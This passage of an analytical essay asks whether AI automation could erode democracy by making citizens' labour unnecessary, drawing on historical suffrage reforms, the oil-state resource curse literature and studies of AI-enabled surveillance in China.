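| Repression that costs 25% of income | 41.25 | 3.75 |
| Repression that costs 10% of income | 49.50 | 4.50 |

Democracy costs the elite about 17% of its income, so the elite extends the vote if repression would cost 25%. If better surveillance or more obedient troops cut the cost of repression to 10%, the elite represses instead, even though the poor are just as angry and would gain just as much from a successful revolt.

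Greater inequality can also lead the elite to choose repression over democracy. If the elite's share of income rises from 55% to 75%, and the waste from taxation grows with the square of the tax rate, the poor would vote for a tax of about 29%, and democracy would cost the elite 26% of its income. Repression, at the old cost of 25%, would then be cheaper. Premises 3 and 5 therefore reinforce each other, because an elite that owns more has more to lose from sharing power and can justify spending more to avoid it.

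The elite's need for labour affects the inequality indirectly, through κ, the cost of repression. An elite that jails its workers or provokes a general strike loses the income from its own factories, but it would keep that income if the factories ran without workers. The rest of κ is the cost of paying soldiers and police and keeping them loyal. Automation could also make revolt more tempting, since robots would work just as well for rebels who captured them, but the rebels would have to get past the guards first.

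An elite might try to give away a little power and keep the rest. In *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson explain why this can be dangerous. If the poor don't know how strong the regime is, they may take a small concession as a sign of weakness and demand more. Louis XVI called the Estates-General in 1789 and lost the throne. A regime that fears this will either crush its opponents or give them full democracy, and it is more likely to crush them if the cost of repression falls.

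### What happened in Britain

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and unrest came before each reform. The Luddite riots, the Peterloo Massacre and the Swing riots took place in the two decades before 1832. Riots broke out in Hyde Park the summer before the 1867 act. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, told the House of Lords that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

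The new voters also got roughly what the model predicts. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% by 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that the Gini coefficient for income climbed to 0.63 in 1871 and fell to 0.44 by 1901, though historians dispute the figures.

In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck tested whether riots helped cause reform or only coincided with it. They studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm labourers rose up across the English countryside. They located 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within ten kilometres of each constituency. The riots peaked between two general elections, and constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards politicians who favoured reform. The lowest estimate attributes about half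 of the reformers' gains to the riots. Aidt and Franck also predicted the riots' spread using travel time from the Kent village where they began, which gave larger estimates. At most 3% of the English population could vote, so the study measures fear among people who already had some power.

The same researchers found less fear in Parliament, where the reform bill survived its second reading in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, by Aidt and Franck, compares how members voted with what had happened in their constituencies. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members more than violence did. Riots in towns had some effect, but riots in the countryside had none, perhaps because most members didn't live in the places they represented. Some members also supported the bill because their area stood to gain seats. Each of these influences was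 large enough to change the result, though with a majority of one, even a small influence could have done so.

Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, also doubt that the danger of revolution alone was great enough to persuade the elite. They think that part of the elite wanted a government that spent money on public goods rather than on favours. However, Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, found that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. Threat and persuasion are hard to separate, because a minister could read a petition with thousands of signatures both as an opinion and as a sign of how many people might revolt.

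The Swing rioters complicate premise 4. Threshing machines were taking away their winter work, and smashing the machines was one of their main activities. Although their labour was losing its value, they still frightened voters into supporting reform. But the government put the riots down by force, and the 1832 act enfranchised mainly the middle classes. Farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. People whose work is no longer needed can still be dangerous, but an elite may respond by allying with another group.

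### Armies and taxes on the rich

Rulers have also needed soldiers. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass war did more than democracy to bring about high taxes on the rich. When a government forces poor men to risk their lives, people start to ask what the rich are contributing, and a majority can accept a tax on wealth as a fair answer.

Their evidence covers many countries over long periods. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* compares how the vote and mass war affected inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. According to the political science site Good Authority, the two researchers found that mass warfare mattered more than electoral democracy. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez also found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served substantially raised top income tax rates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive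 income taxation?* (2015).

This doesn't fit easily with Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which the poor get the vote and then tax the rich, but both could be partly right. If so, voting is a better way to secure public services than to limit what the richest people own. British voters got schools, pensions and unemployment insurance before 1914, whereas taxes high enough to shrink a great fortune mostly came with the world wars.

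In *War, inequality, and taxation*, a study of up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. The rich have their own reason to resist higher taxes in wartime because they expect to lose property in the war. This condition matters for premise 3 because a rich enough elite can block the taxes even while it depends on other people to defend the country.

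Mass armies depended on technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) traces their rise and decline using data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. In the nineteenth century, railways made it possible to move and feed millions of soldiers, and armies grew sharply. Late in the twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful, so states began to need fewer soldiers well before AI could replace any.

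Later events partly test premise 4. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top rate of income tax fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, reports their view that support for high taxes on the rich faded along with memories of the wars. Yet no rich democracy took the vote away from people it no longer needed to conscript, although the vote stopped delivering some of what it had before, such as those high taxes. Governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so the test doesn't cover full automation.

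### The price of weapons

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell wrote in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the best weapons are expensive or difficult to produce, and that ordinary people have a chance when they are cheap and simple. Tanks, battleships and bombers favour governments. Muskets were effective and almost any country could make them, which Orwell thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. Later, cheap rifles let the Boers and the Tibetans fight for their independence.

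In the model, κ is higher when weapons are cheap and widely held than when only the state can afford them. Orwell expected the atomic bomb to lower κ a great deal. He thought two or three superstates would own the bomb, agree not to use it on each other and rule everyone else in a stable order, which he compared to the slave empires of antiquity.

Orwell was right that the bomb would be expensive but largely wrong about its political effects. Britain and France built it and remained democracies. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of warheads, because nuclear weapons are little use against a crowd in one's own capital, and the soldiers who might have cleared Moscow's streets that August held back. Orwell's rule seems to need narrowing to the cost of the weapons a government can use on its own citizens and the number of people needed to use them. Until now,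 even the most expensive of these weapons have needed crews. A tank takes three or four people, any of whom may refuse to help use it against a crowd.

Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Cheap drones could help them this century as muskets once did, but not if governments can shoot the drones down with automated defences that only governments can afford.

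### Scarce labour after the Black Death

If rulers share power with people they need, a sudden shortage of workers should set workers free. The plague of 1347 to 1351, which killed at least a third of Europe's people, came close to a test of this idea. English landowners tried to hold wages down, and in 1351 Parliament fixed them at their pre-plague level. The law was hard to enforce because a lord with an unharvested field would quietly pay another lord's runaway serf more than the legal rate. Rebels who marched on London in 1381 to demand an end to serfdom were defeated, but serfdom still gradually disappeared over the following century.

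In eastern Europe, by contrast, lords in Prussia, Poland and later Russia responded to the labour shortage by tying peasants to the land. Under Russia's law code of 1649, a lord could reclaim a runaway peasant no matter how many years had passed.

The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why a shortage of workers can lead to either higher pay or forced labor. When land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers can demand nearly everything they produce, so landowners have the most to gain from taking away their freedom. Whether landowners succeed depends on how well workers can resist or escape. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that villages in western Europe had long experience of resisting their lords together, while lords' agents had founded and run many of the villages in the east. Other historians stress that the east had fewer strong towns where runaways could hide.

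So valuable labour didn't bring freedom to people who couldn't organise or leave. This counts against a simple version of premise 4 but doesn't refute the premise, which says that people lose power when nobody needs them, not that being needed always gives them power. The example of the eastern lords also shows that being needed can be dangerous, since lords would have had no reason to enserf people whose work was worthless. If labour loses its value, people are more likely to be neglected or evicted than enserfed.

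England's later history is a better test of whether freedom survives the loss of bargaining power. The population recovered in the sixteenth century and real wages fell by roughly half, but serfdom did not return. By then law and custom treated labourers as free, and landowners mostly didn't try to reverse this. Instead they raised rents and enclosed common land, which the law allowed, so institutions protected labourers' freedom but not their living standards. Labour had become cheap, but landowners still needed it to bring in the harvest.

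### Dictatorships that needed their workers

Rulers did not always share power with the soldiers and workers they needed. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people into uniform during the Second World War and needed every factory worker it could find. Yet its people couldn't vote Stalin out, and from 1940 it was a crime for them to quit their jobs without permission.

Informers and police made it nearly impossible for Soviet workers to act together, so the state could get their labour without bargaining for it. When workers did manage to act, the state made concessions. In 1962 strikers in Novocherkassk protested against a rise in food prices, and troops shot dead more than 20 people. The government then avoided raising the prices of basic foods for decades. In Poland, the Solidarity trade union had about 10 million members by 1981. The government imposed martial law and banned the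 union, but the economy kept failing, and in 1989 the Communists had to negotiate with Solidarity and then lost power.

According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the threat of communism after 1945 led South Korea to redistribute half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Both became fairly equal, and neither became a democracy until the late 1980s or after. Singapore has low inequality by their figures and little pressure for political change. In El Salvador and white-ruled South Africa, where inequality was high, elites had so much to lose from democracy that they preferred repression for most of the twentieth century. In their model, democracy emerges at middling levels of inequality, when the poor have reason to revolt and the rich have less to lose by giving in.

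These cases suggest that being needed brings people material benefits more reliably than it brings them power. Automation could therefore threaten those benefits as well as political rights. A dictator who subsidises bread to keep the factories running has less reason to do so once the factories no longer need workers. South Africa and Poland suggest that workers could also lose a chance to win power later. Both governments depended on workers they had shut out of politics, and strikes helped to make their rule unsustainable. That dependence gave workers a way to win power eventually, sometimes after decades, and automation would remove that dependence.

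### Votes given without a threat

People have also won the vote when revolution was unlikely. All British women had it by 1928, although the suffragettes, who cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations before the First World War, never came close to overthrowing the government. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing social values explain this reform better than fear of revolution does. They argue that votes for women moved little income from rich to poor, so the elite could act on its principles without losing much.

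The United States is another exception. Its northern and western states gave the vote to nearly all white men by the early 1820s, and the remaining states followed by the end of the 1840s, with relatively little conflict. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff have argued that new western states offered generous voting rules to attract settlers. If that is right, white men did owe the vote to their value as workers and taxpayers, but they didn't have to threaten a revolt to get it because they could move to a state like Ohio.

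Ideas seem to have persuaded elites most where generosity cost them little. This offers some hope that the owners of an automated economy would pay for everyone's comfort, but less that they would share control. An owner would hardly notice giving away 1% of an enormous income, but letting the majority set the tax rate would allow other people to take the whole fortune. The British elite conceded that power under pressure in the nineteenth century, and there is much less evidence of elites conceding it from conviction alone.

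It is harder to say how long such convictions last. Hume thought that long-standing arrangements come to seem right simply because they are old, which would explain why almost nobody in a rich democracy now proposes taking the vote from pensioners. He also noticed that a group with great property and even a small constitutional share of power can gradually expand that share until it matches its property, as the House of Commons had done at the Crown's expense. The owners of an automated economy would start with more than a small share of power.

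### The Gilded Age

American industrialists of the late nineteenth century were about as dominant as any private citizens have been in a democracy, but laws eventually limited their power. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the order to break up John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Two constitutional amendments in 1913 allowed a federal income tax and let voters, instead of state legislatures, choose senators. The top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918 and 94% in 1944.

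Elections and courts clearly did much of this, and so did ideas. Journalists such as Ida Tarbell, who investigated Standard Oil, convinced the public that the companies had cheated. War can explain the peaks in the top tax rate in 1918 and 1944, but not the increases in the 1930s. The rate fell to 25% in the 1920s, then rose to 63% in 1932 and 79% in 1936, when the country was at peace and in a depression.

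Workers' bargaining power is harder to measure, but it was always a factor. In 1902 more than 100,000 coal miners went on strike, and President Theodore Roosevelt feared that cities would have no fuel for the winter. He pushed the mine owners into arbitration, and the miners got a 10% raise. The owners had money, guards and many political allies, but they gave way because they couldn't dig the coal themselves. Reformers in Congress could count on similar pressure from workers for the next forty years, but in an automated economy they would have to rely on votes and arguments alone.

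The reforms also reduced the fortunes themselves less than people often assume. The break-up of Standard Oil made Rockefeller richer, because he kept his shares in its successor companies and their prices rose. But he lost control over the price of oil, which may have done more to limit the concentration of power than shrinking his fortune would have.

The reforms were slow as well. Congress passed an income tax in 1894, the Supreme Court struck it down the following year, and its supporters took another 18 years to amend the Constitution. They had time because railways and refineries took decades to build, and the owners still needed workers in the meantime. If automated industry doubled within months, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might, it would double dozens of times during an 18-year delay.

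## The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money without needing much work from their citizens, usually because they sell oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. As Ross explains in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the usual definition is that foreigners pay for the resource, the money goes directly to the government, and only a few people help generate that income. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya have all at times received more than half of their revenue this way.

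A government funded by oil gains less from looking after its people. Suppose, with invented figures, that $10,000 of schooling raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $100,000. A government that taxes income at 30% gets $30,000 back, so it has a financial reason to fund the school even if the ruler doesn't care about children. An oil-funded government with no income tax gets nothing back directly. The same reasoning applies to a clinic that keeps people fit for work.

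Oil money may also weaken demands for accountability. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money, and the government can use oil revenue to buy support or pay for more police. Ross notes that some specialists doubt the argument about taxes. John Waterbury, for example, found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

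### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI would give governments and companies the same incentives as oil does, but stronger. Their premise is that powerful organisations look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. For example, Silicon Valley companies offered programmers free meals and laundry because they badly needed them.

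Their next premise is that AI is more like oil than like the steam engine. It takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and it can earn money without many workers. Governments would then depend on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in rich countries. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching whether other countries' reliance on AI for revenue moves towards those levels.

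Writers who compare AI wealth to oil wealth conclude that governments would stop investing in people. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might also fall behind one that didn't.

The argument goes beyond the oil case because oil states still need some of their people. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut the country's output by more than half, and the Shah fled the following January. A government with automated power stations and data centres would not face such a strike. Drago and Laine add that AI and robots could replace soldiers and officials too. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia has been doing this, and has loosened its restrictions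 on women at the same time. AI revenue would not run out in the same way, so a government that relied on it would not have that reason to develop other industries.

Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives, but think the incentives usually prevail in the long run. In one of their examples, which fits Orwell's rule about the price of weapons, scarce bronze gave power to a small warrior elite, and iron later spread power more widely because it could arm whole armies. But such changes took centuries, so they don't show how quickly a modern democracy would yield to these incentives.

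### Losing influence without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loss of leverage that could happen without anyone intending it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems can't run without people. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

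The economy produces coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it. Culture also depends on people, since a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. States need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order.

AI could remove all these forms of dependence through ordinary decisions. A finance ministry might replace its tax inspectors to save money, and an army might buy autonomous drones because a rival has them. Both would then need the public less, though neither wants to weaken it. Organisations that refuse to automate may lose out to those that automate.

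Drago and Laine expect people to remain in charge at the top, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even presidents and executives could come to rely on AI advice they can't check, until no human really directs events. Although that would not be rule by an elite, the people who own the machines could gain a great deal of power before that point without seeking it, so there would be no conspiracy to expose.

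Redistribution might not restore people's lost influence, because the state would no longer depend on them. They would instead come to depend on the state, as Imas also warned.

Kulveit and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that institutions have served people only because the institutions needed them. English labourers kept their legal freedom in the sixteenth century after their bargaining power had collapsed, so law and custom can give people some protection for a long time without it.

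### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross's 2001 study covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It compared their democracy scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, with their oil exports as a share of the economy, allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the score five years earlier. Oil dependence as high as Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not.

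The effect was much larger in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. Ross's model predicts that its score will fall by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Kuwait differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of whatever stays constant, such as geography. Ross tried this and reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

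In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) mainly compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Greater reliance went with less democracy in eight countries and more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

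In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil, and oil made no clear difference to democracy. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

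They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratized much more. If patients on a drug improve slightly while untreated patients recover fully, the drug probably isn't helping.

The effect they found is modest. Raising oil income by one standard deviation, about $2,600 a person, lowers a country's score on a 100-point scale by 1 to 4.7 points over five years, depending on whether the break is dated to 1980 or 1984. They tried several dates for the break, which makes the result a little less convincing, but the nationalisations are an independent reason to expect one at about that time.

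A later challenge came from *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (Waldner and Smith, 2020), which points out that Britain repeatedly stopped Saudi Arabia from absorbing Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and what became the United Arab Emirates. Britain wanted secure oil, and its protection also helped entrench the ruling families. Without that protection, these five oil-rich autocracies would probably be Saudi provinces and wouldn't count as separate cases. When Waldner and Smith corrected for this, the effect of oil on the survival of autocracies became negligible.

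Most studies still find some effect. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites a review that statistically combined 29 studies and found that oil reduces democracy. But *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect on democracy scores, civil liberties or political rights. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, though there is substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

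The best-supported claim is that oil money has probably helped existing autocracies survive since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. If AI revenue worked the same way, it would do more to keep the Chinese government in power than to end elections in the United States.

### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf

Norway got rich from oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, when Drago and Laine wrote about it. They attribute Norway's success to good government and quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country already had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts when it discovered oil. Few countries without these could develop them quickly.

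Norway has remained a democracy through its oil windfall, but its government has always needed its citizens' work. About 70% of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on Norwegians' wages and spending. Norway is therefore not evidence that a democracy would survive if its citizens' work became worthless.

Botswana had far less time to prepare, because it discovered diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence was voted out and left office. In 1995 its mineral exports equalled 35% of the economy, the highest share on Ross's list. His 2001 estimates imply that this should have lowered its democracy score by about 1.6 points out of 10. Historians often credit Botswana's democracy to its village assemblies, where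 people could criticise their chiefs long before independence. Botswana may be less of an exception than it seems, since Ross's later review found that petroleum is the only resource consistently linked to less democracy.

Guyana is a more recent test. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and oil now supplies over 37% of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused for five months to accept the result, though it eventually gave up power. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) traces this apparent case of the resource curse to older causes, mainly ethnic division and winner-take-all electoral rules. Oil revenue was only beginning to arrive at the time, so the case is better evidence of how a democracy copes with the prospect of oil wealth than of what decades of it would do.

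The Gulf monarchies are the strongest evidence against the idea that rulers neglect people whose work they don't need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the private-sector work. Citizens get well-paid government jobs, free health care and subsidised housing. They fare much better than the foreign workers the economy depends on, who often live in crowded dormitories and whose employers can have them deported.

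These citizens have little say in how they are governed. Kuwait was a partial exception because it had an elected parliament that could question ministers, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced more than $100 billion of new spending and kept political power within the royal family.

Fear of rebellion explains some of the welfare spending in oil states. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Oman's rulers faced an organised rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and Eibl and Hertog argue that the government built schools and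 clinics to win over people who might have joined it.

They then tested the idea on other countries. In oil states where a movement had tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states where none had. They didn't expect separatist rebellions to have the same effect, since people who want their own country are harder to placate with clinics.

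This counts against the hope that the owners of an automated economy would look after everyone because it would cost them so little. Equatorial Guinea's president could have prevented thousands of children's deaths with a small part of the oil money and didn't. Drago and Laine also argue that a government with advanced AI could spot rebels early and defeat them with drones, and so would have less reason to buy peace. But Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. Oman's programmes lasted for decades after the rebellion ended. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether people have a guaranteed income before their work loses its value.

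### Is AI enough like oil?

One objection is that AI companies have to keep inventing because competitors can copy a model within months, whereas an oil field can't be copied and pays its owner for decades. Ross notes in his 2015 review that researchers now usually leave crops out of the resource curse, partly because farmers produce them rather than extract them. In an earlier paper, he suggested why crops might be politically harmless: they generate little rent, the income goes to private sellers, and growing them takes many workers.

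Like oil, AI could eventually need few workers, but as with crops, private sellers earn the money first and the government receives only what it can tax. If competition leaves AI companies little profit to tax, a government could still raise revenue that does not depend on people's wages by taxing the owners of chips, land and power stations, or the companies that use AI instead of staff.

Private ownership of AI may be a more important difference. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to protect autocrats only after governments had taken the profits from foreign companies. As long as AI profits belong to companies, a president has to bargain with executives to get them, which could limit the president's power without necessarily helping anyone else. A data centre is also easier to relocate than an oil field, so a government might try to keep AI companies by offering them reliable courts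 and low taxes while neglecting its schools.

Another objection is that democratic institutions would hold, as Norway's did. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found evidence of a curse when they did not account for each country's earlier institutions. This suggests that those institutions may explain some of what researchers have blamed on oil. Drago and Laine largely agree that democracy offers protection and think it is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. But they worry that strong democracies are rare and that AI would test them harder than oil did.

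They also expect competition between countries to put those that are generous to their citizens at a disadvantage, but this pressure might be fairly weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that two fully automated countries each turn half of their output into new machines and grow by 25% a year. If one of them diverts 2% of its output from machines to its citizens, its growth falls to 24%. After 50 years, its rival's economy is about 1.5 times as large. That gap could matter in a war, but the countries would have decades to negotiate. The generous country would lose no growth if the 2% came from what its owners spend on yachts instead of from machines.

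### Who would buy the output?

Companies need customers, and most customers live on wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If nobody earned a wage, it seems companies would have nobody to sell to, so the rich would have to give everyone else money to protect their own interests.

A single company can't act on this reasoning. A carmaker that pays its workers an extra $1 million might get $20,000 back in car sales, and the rest would go to landlords, supermarkets and other companies. Each company therefore gains by cutting its own wage bill, even if each would prefer that the others didn't cut theirs.

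The owners as a group don't need mass consumers either. Suppose an automated economy produces goods worth 100 a year and all the income goes to its owners. They might spend 20 on their own comfort, 50 on new machines and 30 on weapons and rockets. All the goods are sold, even though ordinary households buy nothing. Drago and Laine describe an economy like this, in which companies that own land, energy, computers and robots mostly trade with one another and with governments. The owners only have to want things that the machines can make. If they hoarded money instead of spending it, their sales and profits would fall.

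Owners also can't get richer by giving customers the money to buy their goods. Suppose they pay $100 in tax, the government hands it out, and people spend it on the owners' goods, which cost $60 to make. The owners have their $100 back, but they have used up $60 of materials and machine time that they could have used for themselves. They might still choose to do this as a gift.

Oil states already work partly in this way, because foreigners buy the oil and the government can prosper while its people have little to spend. The world has no foreign customers, so demand in a fully automated world economy would have to come from its owners. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people outside this economy could be worse off than they are now, even if production soared. A family living on a small allowance might have plenty of cheap entertainment but be unable to outbid data centres for land and electricity.

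The objection is much stronger while automation is under way. If millions of people lost their wages within a few years, factories built to serve them would stand idle and the owners would lose money. Giving people money would then cost the owners little, because the idle factories could supply the extra goods. Supermarkets, carmakers and websites funded by advertising would have good reason to lobby for such payments. But as owners converted those factories to make robots or rockets, fewer companies would depend on ordinary customers, and lobbying for the payments would weaken.

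## The falling cost of surveillance and persuasion

Oman's government built schools and clinics partly to win over people who might have joined a rebellion. A ruler can also find likely rebels early and stop them, or persuade the public that there is nothing to rebel against. Part of Premise 5 is that AI makes control cheap to maintain by making both easier. The evidence is much stronger for surveillance than for persuasion.

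### Following one person

In 2012 all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that police had carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following somebody for a month took so many agents that police rarely did it.

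Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it would cost federal agents to follow one car around the clock. They counted only marginal costs, such as wages, fuel and service fees, not the price of the equipment.

| Method | Agents needed | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unmarked cars | 5 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper and one car | 2 | $70,760 | $105 |
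| GPS tracker | 2, for two hours in total | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company's location data (Sprint) | 0 | $30 | $0.04 |

An agent costs about $50 an hour, and agents account for nearly all the expense of the older methods. A covert team needs five cars to cover every way the suspect might turn. The beeper still needs two agents throughout, so it saves only about 60%, whereas the GPS tracker needs them only to fit and remove it. The phone prices date from 2009, and each company set its own. For a month of the same data, Sprint charged $30 and T-Mobile charged $2,800.

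The number of people available to watch others used to limit surveillance. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, keeping a team of five on one person around the clock takes about 17 full-time agents, each working 2,600 hours a year. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 91,000 full-time staff in 1989. If they had all done only this, they could have followed about 5,400 of the country's 16 million people. The Stasi relied instead on a huge network of informers, each of whom it had to recruit and trust.

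Bankston and Soltani proposed that judges should treat a new tracking method as a violation of privacy when it costs a tenth as much as the old one, so that the law replaces the protection that high costs used to give. A ruler who controls the courts can ignore such a rule.

### Reading what the machines collect

These estimates also leave out the cost of examining what the trackers record. Somebody had to look at the map, watch the video or listen to the call, so a government could collect far more than its staff could review. AI removes much of this limit.

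A rough calculation suggests how much AI could cut the cost of surveillance. Suppose a person speaks and types 15,000 words a day, or about 20,000 tokens. At 99 cents per million tokens, the average price that IT Masters Mag reported for September 2026, an AI model could read all of it for 2 cents a day, or about $7 a year. A human analyst would need an hour a day, which at $50 an hour comes to over $18,000 a year. Without AI, a country would need one full-time analyst for every seven people. With AI, a country of 10 million people could do the reading for around $72 million a year, although collecting and transcribing the conversations would add a good deal to that.

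Errors are a bigger obstacle than price. Suppose 1,000 of those 10 million people are planning a revolt, and the system correctly identifies 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Police who must convince a judge would have to investigate the whole list, and they would again be short of staff. Cheap reading is most useful to rulers who face few legal limits. A government that can take away people's passports or jobs without proof could use the list immediately, and it might not mind the mistakes much, since they would give everybody a reason to be careful.

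### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether automated surveillance works comes from Chinese local governments. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. Security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

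Unrest leads officials to buy more facial recognition technology. When unrest in an area of China rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because areas with unrest might differ from others in ways that also affect purchases, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38.

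It is harder to test whether the technology then reduces unrest, because police buy most of it for areas where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly weather that usually goes with protests affected unrest in different areas. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, the effect was about a quarter smaller. The same increase in a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by half. Cameras alone made no difference, as one would expect if police had been short of people to watch the footage.

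These results have some weaknesses. Although the weather is random, cities' purchases of the technology are not, and better-run cities might both buy more of it and have less unrest. But facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against this explanation. The basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level, although the statistical evidence gets stronger when the analysis accounts for population. The count of unrest comes from news reports, so if police kept incidents out of the news, they would appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. But their data end in 2020, before AI models could read people's messages well, so surveillance may be more effective now.

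The study also bears on premise 4. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, this lowers κ, the cost of repression. It also leaves fewer patrol officers who might choose to ignore what they see.

Repression also helped the industry. Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for shops and other businesses, and their chance of starting to export tripled. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy this technology from China, above all in years when they face unrest.

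### What an elite would do with cheap persuasion

A ruler who could cheaply change what people want would have fewer opponents to watch. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how an elite that needs majority support would use this ability.

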